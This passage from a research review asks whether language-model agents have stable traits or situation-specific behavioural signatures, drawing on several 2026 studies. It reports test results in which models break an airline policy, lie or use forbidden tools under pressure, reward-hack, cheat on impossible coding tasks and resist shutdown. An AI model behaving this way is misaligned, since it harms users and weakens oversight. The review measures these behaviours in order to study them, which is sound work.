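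A good match between model and harness is useful information for someone buying the finished product, but misleading noise for someone ranking models for use in other harnesses. Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether some models did especially well on particular tasks in particular harnesses, because few of the benchmarks' runs repeated the same combination of model, task and harness.

### The human benchmark

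Psychologists have divided human behavior into person, situation and their interaction since the early 1960s. Lee Cronbach's theory of test reliability treated a person's uneven answers to different questions as measurement error. Endler and Hunt, two of his colleagues at the University of Illinois, realized that if each question describes a different situation, this "error" is the interaction between person and situation.

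*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) reviews the results. The first three columns of figures in the table are shares of the total variance. The last two are calculated from those shares and show how much of the differences between people, and of the changes between situations, is due to the interaction of person and situation.

| Measure | Person | Situation | Interaction | Interaction in differences between people | Interaction in changes between situations |
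|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five, Dutch and Italian students | 12% | 12% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| Big Five, Dutch students, including ratings by peers | 20% | 12% | 20% | 50% | 63% |
| Anxiety in described situations, 22 samples | 8% | 7% | 17% | 68% | 71% |
| Anxiety with particular people | 15% | 3% | 37% | 71% | 93% |
| How supportive someone finds particular people | 27% | 7% | 62% | 70% | 90% |

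In the last two rows, the situations are other people. For example, members of a therapy group each rated how anxious every other member made them. These ratings depended mostly on who was rating whom, so a member might make one person nervous and put everyone else at ease.

For the Big Five, about half of the differences between people depend on the situation. On these figures, trait psychologists are right that a person's average matters as much as the interaction, and Mischel and Shoda's supporters are right that a trait score misses half of what distinguishes one person from another. However, most of the data are self-reports, sometimes about imagined situations, such as receiving a police summons. Where people answered only once about each situation, the measured interaction also includes random variation, so the true figure may be lower.

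### Ten models and 107,083 words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) applied the full equation to language models in *Machine individuality*. They asked ten open models to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant a word is, how masculine or feminine it is, and at what age people learn it. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, which produced 74.9 million usable ratings.

Their names for the terms can mislead readers who know the psychological debate.

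| Kriegmair and Wulff's term | What it describes | Term in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | The models' shared opinion of a word | Situation |
| Bias | How high a model's ratings are on average | Model |
| Idiosyncrasy | A model's own reaction to a particular word | Interaction |
| Residual | Differences between repeated ratings | Noise |

"Trait" was the largest systematic source of variance, at 32.1 percent. This means that the models largely agreed about the words, and it is not evidence that they have traits.

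The interaction averaged 16.9 percent, ranging from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for masculinity and femininity. It makes up about a third of the changes from one word to the next (16.9 out of 49.0), compared with 50 to 63 percent of the changes between situations in the human Big Five studies. To check that the method itself did not produce the interaction, the researchers simulated data without any interaction 100 times for each scale, and never got a value above 0.033 percent.

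The interactions also formed a pattern across scales. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own unusual ratings on the other scales as from those of other models. This partly answers the objection that the interactions only reflect habits in using numbers. A model that favors the ends of a scale will rate pleasant words higher than other models do and unpleasant words lower, and the equation counts this as interaction. If such habits explained everything, other models' ratings should have predicted a model's deviations about as well as its own did.

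Kriegmair and Wulff locate individuality in the interaction between model and situation, and treat a model's average as response bias. That is reasonable for ratings, where a model that rates everything a point higher probably just uses the scale differently. But it would be a mistake for honesty, because if one agent lies more than others in every situation, its higher average is what trait theorists mean by a trait.

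The bigger problem is that rating words is different from acting in a situation. A model that associates "theft" strongly with morality might still take money if it had access to a company's accounts. The researchers suggest that a model's ratings of so many words show how it would evaluate almost any situation, but they leave open whether the ratings predict behavior. The study therefore establishes that models can have stable patterns of their own, but it doesn't measure how strongly these patterns show up in their behavior.

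### Airline rules, exam points and forbidden tools

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied conduct more directly. They mainly wanted to know whether models can predict their own behavior, but first they had to measure how much of that behavior was specific to each model. They used nine tests and nine models from six developers. Three of the models were entered twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

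Each test has several *conditions*, and the researchers measured how often each model showed the behavior in each one. In the most agent-like test, a model handles customer service for an airline under a policy of about 1,300 words. A simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The software would allow it, so the model violates the policy unless it refuses. Each condition in this test is a different task, which the model attempts eight times.

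To find the part specific to a model, the researchers correlated its rates across conditions with the average rates of the other models. Call this correlation r. Even a perfect predictor would fall short of a correlation of 1, because a small number of runs measures each rate imprecisely. They estimated the highest correlation it could reach, the *ceiling*, by simulating pairs of repeated measurements. The model-specific share is

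1 − (r / ceiling)²

The squared term is the part of the model's repeatable variation that follows the other models' pattern, and the share is the rest.

This measures distinctive profiles, as the three office agents illustrate. C's rates rise and fall exactly as the average of A's and B's does, so r is 1 and C's share is zero, even though C asks far more often than they do. A's rates correlate −.32 with the average of the other two, so with perfect measurement its share would be .90. As in the camp study, the correlation ignores average levels, and comparing each model with the others removes the pattern they share.

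The share covers slightly less than the interaction in the equation. If one model responded to the same situations as the others but twice as strongly, there would be an interaction in the equation, but the correlation between its responses and theirs would still be 1.

The table gives the results for eight of the nine tests.

| Behavior | Conditions | Correlation with other models | Model-specific share |
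|---|---|---|---|
| Answering knowledge questions correctly | 23 | .83 | About .04 |
| Choosing a wrong exam answer that earns more points | 23 | .89 | About .10 |
| Lying under pressure | 9 | .73 | Between .10 and .62 |
| Giving up a correct answer when a user objects | 23 | .67 | Between .10 and .62 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 | .46 | .62 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | 7 | .38 | .69 |
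| Treating applicants differently by age, race or sex | 33 | .31 | .76 |
| Breaking the airline's policy | 7 | −.09 | About .97 |

Models find the same academic subjects hard, so they hardly differ in where they get answers wrong. But they break the airline's policy on quite different requests, so knowing which requests lead other models to break it is practically no help in predicting which ones will lead a given model to do so.

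The tests with the low shares at the top, which measure knowledge, exam points and giving up correct answers, use academic subjects as their conditions. These subjects differ in topic and difficulty but all put the model in the same kind of position, so the low shares do not show that models would respond alike to different kinds of temptation.

The highest share is the least certain. It rests on a correlation across seven conditions, and such a correlation can easily be off by several tenths. The same correlation was .32, compared with −.09, on a separate set of conditions that the researchers had used to tune their methods. That would put the share between .80 and .90 rather than close to 1.

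The shares are also upper bounds, partly because the average of the other models only imperfectly estimates what all models have in common. If the shared pattern and the individual ones are equally strong, the true share is .50. With ten other models in the average, the formula gives about .55 because their peculiarities don't fully cancel out. With only two, it gives .67. Adding several similar models to the comparison would also change the result. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the shares to rank the tests, not as exact quantities.

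The analysis also had to leave out some models. GPT-5.5, for instance, never used a forbidden tool in any of the ten conditions, so its average of zero fully describes its behavior in that test, and its rates had no variation to correlate. The shares therefore describe only models that misbehave at least sometimes.

The formula behind the .97 share leaves out noise and differences between the models' averages, so the share does not mean that signatures explain 97 percent of behavior. It is strong evidence against the situationist view that most agents do the same thing in the same situation, but it does not measure how much a trait theorist would miss by relying on an average score.

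### Where models give the same advice

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, found much less individuality. The researchers turned statements from psychological questionnaires into *situational judgment tests*, which describe a realistic dilemma and offer two courses of action. For example, a test might offer a choice between seizing an opportunity immediately and checking the details first. Of the 2,480 scenarios they generated, the researchers kept the 2,262 that three reviewers all approved. For each scenario, ten people chose the action they thought was better, and 25 models each gave advice 20 times.

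The models mostly agreed with each other even where people were almost evenly divided. Individual models were consistent, giving the same recommendation in more than 91 percent of their responses on average. When the researchers took one response from each of ten models by different developers, on average at least 83 percent of these agreed, however divided people were. This measure is the share of responses on the larger side, so ten coin tosses would average about 62 percent. At 83 percent, typically only one or two of the ten models dissented.

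This result favors situationism, since the scenario largely determined the advice. It doesn't show whether the remaining differences between models were traits or interactions. They would be traits if the same models always dissented in favor of caution, and interactions if different models dissented in different scenarios. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026), in a summary of the study with the same title, add that when people disagreed, leading models differed substantially in how much they favored empathy, assertiveness and the other traits on average. So at least some of the difference is in the models' average tendencies, rather than in how they respond to particular scenarios.

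The results may differ from those of the airline test for several reasons. The scenarios asked for advice and made the models commit to one of two actions, with no tools and no customer applying pressure. Developers also train their models on similar material about giving kind and sensible advice, but they may differ more in how they train a model to act when a customer's request, an employer's instructions and a written policy conflict. These explanations are guesses, because no one has varied these features one at a time.

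### What the search for traits threw away

Zhao and colleagues searched for traits in agents' work and found 179 features that were stable within a kind of task. Only 118 of these were also consistent across tasks. The other 61, which they discarded, are candidates for if-then signatures, because models differed reliably in them but in ways that changed with the task.

With many models, the average correlation between tasks roughly equals the share of the variance between models on a task, noise included, that comes from their averages across tasks. This correlation was below .30 for each of the 61 features, while at least 70 percent of the variance was repeatable. So the models' averages account for less than .30/.70, or 43 percent, of the repeatable variance, and the interaction between model and task accounts for more than 57 percent.

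The 79 features that passed every filter have an average correlation between tasks of about .49, and at least 85 percent of the differences in each feature are repeatable. By the same reasoning, interaction accounts for roughly 40 to 50 percent of the repeatable differences between models, even though Zhao and colleagues chose these features for being trait-like. The figure for the Big Five in people is similar, at 50 percent.

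A discarded feature is still only a candidate. Some kinds of task combined several benchmarks, so two models in one group may have worked on different benchmarks, perhaps in different harnesses, which could produce stable differences unrelated to the models. Some correlations between tasks also rest on as few as four models, so a few features probably fell below .30 by chance.

Zhao and colleagues could not have noticed a signature, because their statistical model has terms for task, harness and model but none for the interaction between model and task. The residual includes any such interaction, along with noise. This also affected their last filter, which looked for differences between models. A feature on which models had strong but different patterns across tasks would vary more within each model, and so would be more likely to fail the filter.

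Zhao and colleagues could run a better test with their existing data, which include up to 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness. They could add the missing term to the equation, or split each model's runs in half and correlate the profiles from the two halves, as the summer camp researchers did with the children. For a fair test, they would have to compare models on the same benchmarks in the same harnesses.

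### Where signatures are large, and what data is missing

Signatures look largest where an agent must judge people or is pressed to break rules it has to follow, and smallest where questions have correct answers or models give everyday advice. Agents' style of work falls in between: averages and interactions contribute about equally to the features that Zhao and colleagues kept. A buyer could therefore rely, within limits, on an average score for how much an agent plans aloud, but could rely less on one for how well it follows a company's policy.

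None of these studies measures how much of the behavior comes from model, situation, interaction and noise when agents could break a rule or deceive someone. The 628,653 runs that Järviniemi and colleagues published come closest. The starting odds for each pair of model and environment combine the effects of model, situation and interaction, which an analyst could separate. When the researchers pooled several models, they also assumed that each factor, such as a threat, had the same effect on all of them. An analyst could drop that assumption and measure how much the effects differ between models. Filler had opposite effects on Anthropic's and Meta's models, which suggests that some effects do differ.

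The analyst would have to choose a scale first, because the size of an interaction depends on it. Suppose a goal conflict multiplies the odds of misbehavior by five in two models, raising the rate from 1 to about 5 percent in the first and from 20 to about 56 percent in the second. There is an interaction in percentage points, because the second model's rate rises much more, but none in odds, because both models' odds rise by the same factor. Odds are better for testing whether two models respond to the same things, and percentage points are better for predicting how much harm each will do.

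Even a good analysis of these runs would leave gaps. Järviniemi and colleagues revised their environments until some models misbehaved, and several of the 11 environments are versions of one scenario. A new study could test 20 models in 30 different kinds of situation, running each combination 20 times on each of two occasions some weeks apart. That would take 24,000 runs. Using three harnesses would raise the total to 72,000, about a ninth of what Järviniemi and colleagues collected.

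## Whether conduct carries over, and what makes two situations the same kind

Nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet. A developer who finds that an agent is honest when it writes code wants to know whether it will also be honest with a patient who asks about a rash. Trait theorists expect the honesty to carry over to most situations. Supporters of the if-then view expect it to carry over only to situations of the same kind, so they have to say what makes two situations the same kind.

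### Thirty-three tests of thirteen models

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) examined how well a model's conduct in one test predicts its conduct in others. The OpenAI researchers put 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, through 33 tests of safe and honest behavior, covering deception, flattery, harmful requests, medical advice and *reward hacking* (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). For each pair of tests, they ranked the models on both and correlated the rankings.

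The average correlation between tests was .107, about half of what Hartshorne and May found among schoolchildren. With only 13 models, two unrelated tests can correlate by chance, so the researchers shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times and recalculated the average each time. In 95 percent of the shuffles, the average fell between −.019 and .029. The actual average is low but well above that range, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

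Some of the agreement comes from ability, since a more capable model will make fewer false claims. The researchers measured ability with tests of science, mathematics and programming, and removed the part of each conduct score that the test results predicted. The average correlation fell to .063, still more than chance would produce.

Most pairs of tests differ in both the behavior they measure and the situation, so a low average correlation is less surprising. Tests of the same behavior often agreed. For example, models that declined to answer unanswerable questions in one test tended to notice missing information in another. But two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other.

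### How a weak average and a common factor fit together

The researchers also looked for a common factor with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the largest share of the differences between models. The first combination captured 28.2 percent of the variance. In the shuffled data it captured between 15.3 and 20.8 percent, because with so few models some tests always line up by chance. So there is a common factor, but chance alone would produce more than half of that 28.2 percent.

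A common factor is compatible with an average correlation of .107. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of enough tests is fairly reliable even when the tests correlate this weakly.

| Tests averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one further test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .11 | .11 |
| 5 | .37 | .20 |
| 20 | .71 | .27 |
| 32 | .79 | .29 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .33 |

Even so, an average over 20 tests would be a poor guide to any single further test.

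Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this directly by leaving out each test in turn, finding the common factor in the remaining 32, and correlating it with the models' ranking on the omitted test. The average correlation was .288, almost exactly what the formula implies, and it fell to .165 after they removed the effect of ability. A model's general standing accounts for about 8 percent (.288 squared) of the differences between these models on a new test. The other 92 percent is some mixture of chance and each model's own response to that test. The researchers don't report how repeatable the individual tests are, so we can't tell how much of that 92 percent is a stable pattern.

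### One factor behind 37 behaviors

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a much stronger common factor. They put 24 models from nine developers through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, grouped under honesty, safety, non-manipulation, resistance to attack, acceptance of human control, and scheming. In one scenario, a model has told a user that their business's finances don't work, and the user replies that they have been through a startup accelerator. The model passes if it keeps to its assessment instead of deferring to the credential. Claude Opus 4.5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5.

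Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the rest. The average correlation between behaviors was .54, and the first component captured 60.2 percent of the variance, compared with 7.8 percent for the second.

Self-preservation was the only behavior that did not fit the general factor, with a correlation of −.113. Petrova and Burden conclude that better-behaved models preserve themselves less, but a high score on their scale means good behavior, so a negative correlation would mean the opposite. With only 24 models, the true correlation could easily be zero. The safest reading is that a model's general score does not predict whether it will resist being shut down, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure safety with a single number.

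The choice of models probably explains part of the gap between .54 and .107. OpenAI compared its own recent models, which share much of their training. Both studies included versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, which scored 4.53 and 4.28 in Petrova and Burden's study, near the top of a range from 2.92 to 4.66. If the 13 OpenAI models varied only a third as much in general good conduct as Petrova and Burden's 24 models did, and nothing else changed, an average correlation of .54 would fall to about .107.

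Using one judge may also have raised the correlations. A judge that favors a model's style may score it higher on everything, whereas OpenAI's tests had many formats and graders. On 50 conversations, the scores from the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated .84 with people's scores, but they rarely agreed on which faults a conversation showed. Some scenarios also applied further pressure only to models that had already shown weakness, which gave those models more chances to fail.

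Across 19 of the models, the general factor correlated .72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. If ability affects conduct only through the general factor, controlling for ability would lower the average correlation from .54 to about .36, still far above OpenAI's .063. A general score for good conduct should therefore be useful to a buyer comparing models from many developers, but much less useful for choosing among one developer's recent models.

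### Training on health, testing on code

Correlations across finished models cannot show why behaviors occur together, so Jagadeesh and colleagues also changed a model's conduct through training. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model then wrote conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, from medicine to games. These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's *reinforcement learning*, in which a model's responses receive rewards. A comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it on standard material.

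The trained model did better than the other on 44 of 53 tests that had played no part in the training. Its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

They then trained another model on health conversations alone. It outperformed the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its scores across all 19 were 11.3 points higher on average. On one of these tests, which used programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the score for not cheating rose from .136 to .400.

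The rewards mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. Caution explains some of the gains, since the model trained on all the domains refused 23.9 percent of requests in the conduct tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2 percent. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the cases in which neither model refused. Seven of those 20 tests measured the trained traits directly.

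Su and colleagues had already shown that exaggerated characters spread from one topic to another in small models. The OpenAI result is stronger because the training was closer to what a company would use and the tests were much more varied. It is also compatible with the low correlation between OpenAI's released models. Those models differ in many respects at once, and a change that helps on one test may hurt on another. The two models in this experiment differed in one respect, which pushed conduct in the same direction on most tests.

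The training also made the model less responsive to harmful instructions without making it less responsive to helpful ones. When the researchers told both models to behave like an incompetent medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health and mental health tests fell from .395 to .144, while the trained model's fell only from .455 to .336. When they asked for a careful adviser instead, both models improved by about .09. A single average would hide this difference in if-then pattern.

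Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, found carry-over by changing a model's internal activity instead of its training. They collected pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, such as an outgoing and a reserved one, and looked for features inside an 8-billion-parameter model that were active for one but not the other. They then strengthened or weakened one feature per trait while the model gave advice about a separate set of everyday situations. The model normally recommended the extraverted option 45 percent of the time. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised this to 66 percent, and weakening it lowered it to 40 percent. The feature for openness had almost no effect. These results support a trait-like cause, but they are averages over all the situations, so they cannot show whether it worked equally well in each one.

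### The walk home from the gym

A supporter of signatures could reply that health advice and impossible programming tasks are more alike than they look, because in both the model can give an impressive answer that it has no grounds for. If that makes them the same kind of situation, the if-then view also predicts that honesty will carry over from one to the other. The strength of this reply depends on how we define a kind of situation.

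Psychologists describe situations at three levels, which *Situation Change* (Rauthmann and Sherman, 2016) calls cues, characteristics and classes. *Cues* are outward facts that anyone could record, such as the place, the activity and the people present. *Characteristics* are what the situation means to someone, for instance that it is threatening or dull. *Classes* are groups of situations with similar cues or characteristics, such as work situations.

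The levels don't always change together. Someone who walks home from the gym passes through three places, but if they plan dinner the whole time, the psychological situation stays the same. At other times a change of place brings a new role, as when a parent leaves the children's room to finish some work in the home office.

For an AI agent, the cues include the name of the task, the tools and the type of file. The characteristics include threat, conflicting instructions and whether anyone is watching. An agent sending a newsletter and an agent deciding whether to report its employer's fraud may use the same email tool, but their situations are very different. Deleting a database and canceling a customer's only flight home involve different tools, yet both may do harm that is hard to reverse. Of the 12 factors that Järviniemi and colleagues varied, goal conflict and oversight are characteristics,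 while the date is a cue.

The most widely used list of situation characteristics is DIAMONDS, named after its eight dimensions. They are Duty (does work need doing?), Intellect (does it call for deep thought?), Adversity (is someone under threat?), Mating (is it erotically charged?), pOsitivity (is it enjoyable?), Negativity (could it turn unpleasant?), Deception (is mistrust an issue?) and Sociality (is meaningful contact with others possible?). Duty, Adversity and Deception apply easily to an agent's work. But the list was designed to describe people's daily lives, and it has no dimension for whether an action can be undone or whether anyone will check it.

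Even for people, there is no standard list of situation features. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, know of no generally accepted system for cues or classes, and the several systems for psychological characteristics overlap but don't quite match. They asked 1,596 people in daily life how they saw their situation and how they were behaving. The links between the two varied with the company, the place and the activity, and some reversed, which suggests that characteristics alone are not enough. A tester of agents would therefore do well to record both the setting and its psychological features.

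It also matters who judges a situation's characteristics. One commuter may see a traffic jam as a trap, while another sees the same jam as a chance to listen to music. If we classify the jam by how each of them sees it, we count part of their personality as part of the situation. Rauthmann and Sherman recommend ratings from several people, including some who are not in the situation. This is easy for agents, because people can rate a written scenario before any model is run on it.

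Finally, a whole task is often too large to treat as one situation. Rauthmann and Sherman distinguish a situation from an *episode*, a chain of situations such as a party, where someone greets friends, fetches a drink and gets into an argument. An agent's programming job is also an episode. The agent may read some files, find that a test fails for no clear reason, and then learn that the deadline has moved. Only the last two are likely to tempt it to cheat, and averaging its behavior over the whole job would mix them with many steps that don't test its honesty.

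### What researchers have used as situations

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and to two agent frameworks running on GPT-4o-mini, then described a setting and repeated the questionnaire. The settings were six places, such as a bar and a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage, divorce and losing a job. The models had no assigned persona in this part of the study, so it tested their default character. Some of the reported changes were large. After a described divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points on a scale that goes up to 60.

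These results are weak evidence about how agents behave. The prompt told each model to immerse itself fully in the situation and suggested that the situation might influence its answers, so a model that changed its answers may have been following instructions. The study recorded questionnaire answers rather than conduct, and an AI agent would not face a situation such as losing a marriage. The paper also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash became more open and more extraverted in all six places, but its detailed results list small decreases in both traits, all well within the margin of error.

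In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues assigned personas to GPT-4o-mini. After a divorce, personas high in neuroticism became less neurotic and personas low in it became more so. These shifts may not be an if-then pattern. The low group started at 13.5 on a scale whose minimum is 12, so its score could hardly fall, and any distraction that weakened the persona would have moved both groups toward the middle.

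*Personality Expression Across Contexts* came closer to defining situations psychologically. It used four kinds of conversation and described each in advance by its main emotion, its social goal and how much it called for cooperation.

| Conversation | Emotion | Social goal | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to know someone | Joy | Closeness | Medium to high |
| Disputing a refund | Anger | Power | Low to medium |
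| Agreeing which artworks to save from a fire | Neutral | Achievement | High |
| Comforting someone | Sadness | Closeness | Very high |

Each agent under study had an assigned persona, high or low in one Big Five trait, and talked to a partner with no persona. Another model then rated the agent's personality from the conversation. The difference between high and low personas was clearest when the agents were getting to know someone or choosing artworks, and weaker in the other two settings.

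The agents' behavior also depended on the setting. When choosing artworks, highly neurotic personas reached agreement in 90 percent of conversations and calm ones in 30 percent. In the refund dispute, the figures were 0 and 10 percent. Every percentage is a multiple of ten, so there may have been only about ten conversations of each type, which would make the second difference a single conversation. A larger problem is that each kind of situation appears only once. If personas behave differently in the refund dispute, the cause could be anger, low cooperation, or something peculiar to refunds. Separating these causes would require several angry conversations about different things.

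Wei and colleagues looked for neurons linked to assigned personas, using 30 conversation topics from an existing list as their situations. They found that topics with similar meanings tended to activate similar neurons. To steer a model on a new question, they therefore compared the question with the 30 topics and adjusted the neurons for the most similar ones. This method did slightly better than one that ignored topic, even when the questions had no topic labels.

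A shared topic doesn't make two situations psychologically alike, though. A quarrel about history may have more in common with a quarrel about music than with a history lesson. It would be more relevant to know whether the two quarrels activate similar neurons.

| Situations | Character | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Places and life events | Default; also assigned personas in one model | Questionnaire answers |
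| Four kinds of conversation | Assigned personas | Language, agreement and concessions |
| 30 conversation topics | Assigned personas | Neuron activity and expressed personality |

Most of this work therefore concerns how well a model maintains an assigned role in different settings. It reveals little about the model's character without an assigned role.

### A new "if" for every exception

A serious objection to the if-then view is that, without an agreed list of situations, any inconsistency can be explained away as a difference between situations. Suppose an agent asks before deleting one large folder but deletes another without asking. A defender of the view can point out that the second folder was called "temp" and conclude that the agent doesn't ask about temporary files. If the agent then asks before deleting another temporary folder, the defender can attribute the difference to that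 user being more polite. If this continues, every run becomes its own kind of situation, and the signature fits all the past runs but can't be used to predict the next one.

This can happen to honest researchers as well, because anyone who examines enough features will find some that seem to matter. Imagine an agent that asks at random, half of the time. A researcher has records of 40 runs and checks 20 irrelevant features, each present in half of the runs. For any one feature, the agent's rate of asking with the feature will differ by chance from its rate without it. The standard deviation of this difference is

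√(.25/20 + .25/20) = .16

or 16 percentage points. The largest of the 20 differences will typically be about 34 points. So the researcher can expect to find an "if" that seems to raise the agent's rate of asking from 33 to 67 percent. In new runs the difference would disappear, and predictions based on it would be worse than a simple guess of 50 percent.

Combining features makes the problem much worse. Twelve features, each present or absent, define 4,096 kinds of situation, and few agents will have runs in all of them.

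Trait theorists can protect their view in a similar way. Bauditz and colleagues quote a definition of traits as patterns that are consistent "over time and across relevant situations." If trait theorists can decide afterwards which situations were relevant, no behavior can count against a trait. Situationists can likewise attribute any surprise to some previously unnoticed detail of the surroundings. But this problem is worst for the if-then view, which has the most freedom to fit any result because it allows each agent its own response to each kind of situation.

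### Predicting situations that nobody has tested

Supporters of signatures can answer the objection by giving up that freedom. They have to fix the kinds of situation before they see the behavior, then predict what agents will do in *held-out* situations, which played no part in working out the signatures. Rauthmann and Sherman give similar advice for studies of people. They say researchers who catalog cues should aim for a complete list or take the list from a theory, and should make one up as they go only when exploring.

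The predictions must also be better than those from averages alone:

prediction from averages = agent's average + usual effect of this kind of situation

prediction from signature = prediction from averages + agent's own deviation in this kind of situation

Both predictions must include the situation's usual effect. Otherwise a signature could predict better only because large deletions make every agent more careful, which a situationist would also expect.

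Such a test on the office agents A and B could favor either the signatures or the averages. A asks before 70 percent of large deletions and B before 30 percent, while the averages alone imply 50 percent for each. Suppose people who know nothing about the agents judge that overwriting a customer database is the same kind of situation as a large deletion. The signatures then predict that A will ask 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. If the actual rates are 65 and 35 percent, the signatures are off by 5 points and the averages by 15. If they are 45 and 55 percent, the signatures are off by 25 points and the averages by 5. In that second case, either the signatures are narrower than they seemed or the raters grouped the wrong situations together, and a supporter of signatures is not allowed to invent a new kind of situation to save the prediction.

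The held-out situations have to be new, not just new runs of old ones. An agent may behave the same way each time it reads a scenario because of an accident of wording, and its profile would then be stable but wouldn't apply to anything else. The summer camp study was less exposed to this problem because every instance of teasing involved different words and often different children, so a profile built from one set of occasions had to predict behavior on others that were similar only in kind.

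None of these studies of models has compared how well signatures and averages predict behavior in held-out situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues predicted results on held-out tests, but they did so from a common factor, which tests the trait view. Zhang and colleagues used new situations to check whether a trait-like feature still worked on average. Wei and colleagues came closest to the required test by fixing their topics in advance and using new questions, but they measured how well they could impose a personality, not how well they could predict what a model would do without intervention.

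An analyst could make a first attempt with OpenAI's scores by having people rate the 33 tests for features such as pressure from a user, a chance to cheat, or a threat to the model. The next step would be to estimate how each model responds to these features in 32 of the tests and predict its rank on the remaining one. The common factor achieved an average correlation of .288 on this task, which a signature would have to exceed. With only 33 tests, though, the analyst could use very few features and would have to choose them before looking at the scores.

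## Whether a measured profile belongs to the agent or to the test

Even a profile that predicts an agent's behavior in held-out situations may not describe its character. If every situation in a test uses the same answer format, an agent that habitually chooses the last option will be predictable in the held-out situations too. Skeptics think habits like this explain most published psychological profiles of language models. Their objection applies to both average scores and if-then signatures.

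### Worrying and keeping cool

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, make the most thorough case for this view. They gave 56 models 29 instruments, each a scale or task measuring one trait. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item questionnaire, which 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through questions and through choices such as lotteries.

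Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item indicates more of a trait, and agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues express this as

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

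where keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Here are two made-up models on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3:

| | Trait | Bias | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious model | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreeing model | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

A questionnaire with only the first item would give both models the same neuroticism score. With both items, half the difference between the answers is the trait's distance from the midpoint, and their average minus the midpoint is the bias.

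The same reasoning applies to a whole group. If respondents differ only in the trait, those who score higher on the forward-keyed items score lower on the reverse-keyed ones, so the two sets correlate negatively. If they differ only in bias, those who score higher on one set also score higher on the other, so the correlation is positive. When they differ in both, the covariance between the two sets is

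variance of bias − variance of trait

and its sign shows which is larger. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. It was also negative in people and positive in models for each of the other four traits.

The share of the differences due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2. For neuroticism, this gives 9 percent in people and 84 percent in models. Across the five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16 percent in people and from 81 to 90 percent in models.

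Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the bias was not simply a habit of agreeing. Five models gave the same number for every item. Excluding them lowered the correlations, but all remained positive, between .55 and .74.

These shares describe differences between models, so even a small bias would account for most of the differences if all 56 models had nearly the same personality. But most models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint, so they answered forward- and reverse-keyed items in much the same way. This suggests that the items' content had little influence on their answers.

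### More capable models, and tests that only look reliable

Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased, averaging .23 on the instruments with both kinds of item, compared with .48 for the open models and .09 for the average person. Since 46 of the 56 models were open, the 81 to 90 percent figure probably overstates the problem for the most capable models.

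Bias can also make a poor test look reliable. Psychologists often measure a questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which the Spearman–Brown formula gives from the average correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated .61 on average and alpha reached .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally consider good. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero. Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −.41 for people.

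Epstein's remedy of averaging doesn't help with this, because a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction remains in the average, just as a trait does.

### Answering questions is not acting

Meyer and colleagues studied questionnaires and choice tasks, in which a model picks a number or an option. They did not study agents at work, and they leave open whether models have dispositions that better instruments could detect. After separating out each model's overall bias, Kriegmair and Wulff found that models had stable reactions of their own to particular words.

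Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, list four ways an agent's position differs from that of a model answering questions. An agent receives long, messy input instead of a short description that highlights the moral issue. It composes its own actions instead of choosing from a list, sees the results and adapts, and may have a harness that gives it a memory and a way to plan. They conclude that good answers are weak evidence of safe conduct. By the same reasoning, biased answers are weak evidence that an agent's conduct has no stable pattern.

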